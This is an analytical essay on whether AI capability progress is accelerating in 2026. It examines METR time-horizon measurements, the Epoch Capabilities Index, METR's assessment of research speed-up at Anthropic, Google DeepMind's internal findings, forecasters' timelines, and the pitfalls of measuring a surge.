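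Later work suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even with smoother scores. However, Snell and colleagues (2024) found a way to predict some of these abilities before they appear. When they gave small models extra training on a task, the ability appeared in weaker models than usual, which let them predict in some cases how a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would perform.

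A jump that comes from how a test is scored can still matter. Someone who needs a ten-step calculation has no use for eight correct steps, so an AI may go from useless to useful quite suddenly even if its underlying skill grows smoothly. But anyone tracking the accuracy of single steps would have plenty of warning.

### Tasks that take people longer and longer

The best-known attempt to avoid this problem comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers pay experts to do software tasks, record how long each one takes, and then have an AI agent try the same tasks. The agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and its 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. That length is the time experts take, which reflects how hard the tasks are for people,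 and the AI usually finishes much sooner.

A simple model shows why this gives a smoother trend than an ordinary test score. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. If it gets through an hour without one 90% of the time, its horizon is about 6.6 hours. At 99% it is about 69 hours, and at 99.9% about 693. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon at every level, so steady improvement produces a steady trend.

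METR (2026) reports that the horizon doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR also fitted other curves to the data for models released up to March 2025. One was a hyperbola, which rises faster and faster and becomes infinite at a definite date, as ability does in the growth model when feedback is strong. An exponential curve, which doubles at regular intervals, fitted much better, so there was no sign of a surge up to then.

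The trend in 2026 is less certain because the tests are now almost too easy for the models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts predicting in January that the longest measured horizon would grow from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after the previous record holder. Taken literally, these estimates imply a doubling every two months. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model might have been hardly better than the last one or more than ten times better.

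The interval was so wide because METR had few long tasks. Only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. By May, it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, and gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot. At that rate the time horizon grows 8-fold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the seven-month doubling time for the longer period since 2019. This growth is much faster, but continued exponential growth is not a sudden jump in 2026.

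The new tasks also included some that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A sharp rise in performance on tasks that a computer can check may therefore be weak evidence that AI can choose research directions well, which it would have to do to take over research.

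Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time-horizon charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. OpenAI and Google have published data on real tasks inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from test scores were 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than those in Google's. By OpenAI's data, an AI estimated to handle 33-hour tasks could handle only one-hour tasks at that success rate.

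Some of this gap is expected. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real work is messy and depends on knowing the project. METR says that a two-hour task is one that a newcomer, rather than someone who already knows the code, could do in two hours. A constant gap also wouldn't affect whether there was a surge, since a horizon that was always 33 times shorter would double just as often. But Naam also found that the gap was widening, which matters more here. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the charts predicted.

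### A single score for general capability

Time horizons are measured mainly on software tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many different tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models that were not run on the same tests. GPT-4 scored about 126 in 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in 2025.

The best score on the index began rising faster in 2024. Before reasoning models, it rose by about 6 points a year. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, it has risen by about 14 points a year, in nearly a straight line. The table compares some of the record scores with that line.

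| Record model | Released | Score | Trend line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

Of these models, GPT-5.5 Pro was the furthest above the trend line, by 1.6 points, or about six weeks of progress. Epoch fitted the line to these same models, so we would expect them to lie close to it, but a large jump in 2026 would still have stood out. No model released over the summer had beaten Claude Fable 5's record by mid-August, although the trend had reached 164.5 by then.

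Even the change in 2024 was small by the standards of the AI Impacts technology survey, which counted only jumps worth at least ten years of progress. When the first reasoning models came out, the new trend line was about 4.7 points above the old one, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. The lasting increase in pace mattered more than this jump.

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found the same acceleration on three of four measures. It warned that these mostly covered programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

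The index could still show a jump in the models released in the autumn. If the trend continued, a record-setting model released in early December 2026 should score about 169, with a 90% chance of falling between 165 and 175. A score of 180 would therefore be strong evidence of a break, while 172 would be within the expected range.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic?

Public scores may miss a surge inside a company, because companies use their best models before releasing them. METR looked for such a surge at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its researchers spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined data on unreleased models, computing power and staff.

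Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or it may tune its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do.

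*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the increase in pace, and that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the increase. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

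A single jump is also hard to distinguish from a lasting change of pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and had the same pace before and after, but thinks the scores of internal models rule this out.

Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year. If it makes a one-time jump of 15 points but otherwise keeps its old pace, it gains 30 points in the first year, the same as if its pace had doubled. After two years, the difference is obvious, because the index has gained 45 points with the one-time jump and 60 with the doubled pace. But METR had only about one year of data. The internal models help because they add more data points to that year, including more recent ones.

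A surge requires faster progress to speed up progress again, so even a lasting doubling of the pace would not be enough. A good new tool, for example, can make everybody work twice as fast and then have no further effect. The important question is whether the next doubling comes sooner. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year.

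### Google DeepMind's own measurements

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself in the same month. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for one of the company's new models, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…* (2026) reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind put down to more computing power and more investment by the organisation. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

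If that explanation is right, the model resembles the George Washington Bridge more than the atomic bomb. A company can rise above its own trend once by spending more, but the next model will return to the trend unless the company raises spending again.

But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reports in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both his statement and the October report could be true, though they seem to conflict. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow down without help, and AI might be a major cause of progress while doing just enough to keep the measured rate the same. The two statements may also use different standards. In an interview, any of the many ways AI can help to build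 its successors might count as self-improvement, whereas the report's standard was a significant effect on the whole process.

The companies' results are also closer than "twice as fast" and "no significant speed-up" suggest, because the low end of METR's range, 1.1, would be hard to distinguish from steady progress. The companies measured different models with different tests, so Anthropic's progress might really have sped up while Google DeepMind's did not.

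### How forecasters read the evidence

Forecasters have seen the same results and still disagree widely. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

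AI has crossed the range of human ability very quickly in mathematics, but this may be a poor guide to its progress in AI research. A computer can check a proof but not whether a research direction is promising, and METR's November results suggest that models are still weak at such judgements. Patel's forecast can come true only if models quickly overcome this weakness or AI research needs less of that judgement than people think.

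The AI researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. Erdil therefore takes the possibility of an explosion within about two years seriously, but the late median suggests that Erdil thinks progress could take much longer without one.

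Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to take the shorter estimates seriously. Cotra's prediction for the whole of 2026 looked much too low by March. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But these errors were about the rate of improvement on tasks that a computer can score, so they don't show that forecasters are equally wrong about everything else.

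### Telling a surge from steady growth

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures used. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that none of them has equal units. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but nobody knows whether going from 150 to 160 on a capability index is as big an improvement as going from 140 to 150. Without equal units, a claim that AI is improving faster, or that one model was a huge leap, may only describe the scale. If four models score 10, 20, 30 and 40, progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400, 900 and 1,600, and progress appears to accelerate, although the models and their order are the same.

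Measures in real units avoid this problem but can still mislead. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster only because Anthropic had become a larger part of it.

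For example, suppose one company earns $90 million and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $10 million and grows its revenue tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays the same.

The computing power needed to reach a fixed score, such as GPT-5's score on a given set of tests, is a better measure because it doesn't depend on whether every point represents an equal gain in ability. If the computing power needed were halving each year, a surge in software progress would make each halving come sooner than the last. Researchers could also test directly whether AI is speeding up the work by measuring how much longer a team takes to finish the same project without it. Neither measure would show whether AI had improved at tasks that nobody knows how to score.

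Comparing several companies would also help. If a test has a stretch where small improvements produce large gains in score, as the ten-step test does, every company's scores should rise faster in that stretch, and a company that is six months behind should see the same acceleration six months later. But if one company speeds up because its AI has begun doing the company's research, companies without such an AI should pass through the same scores at their usual pace.
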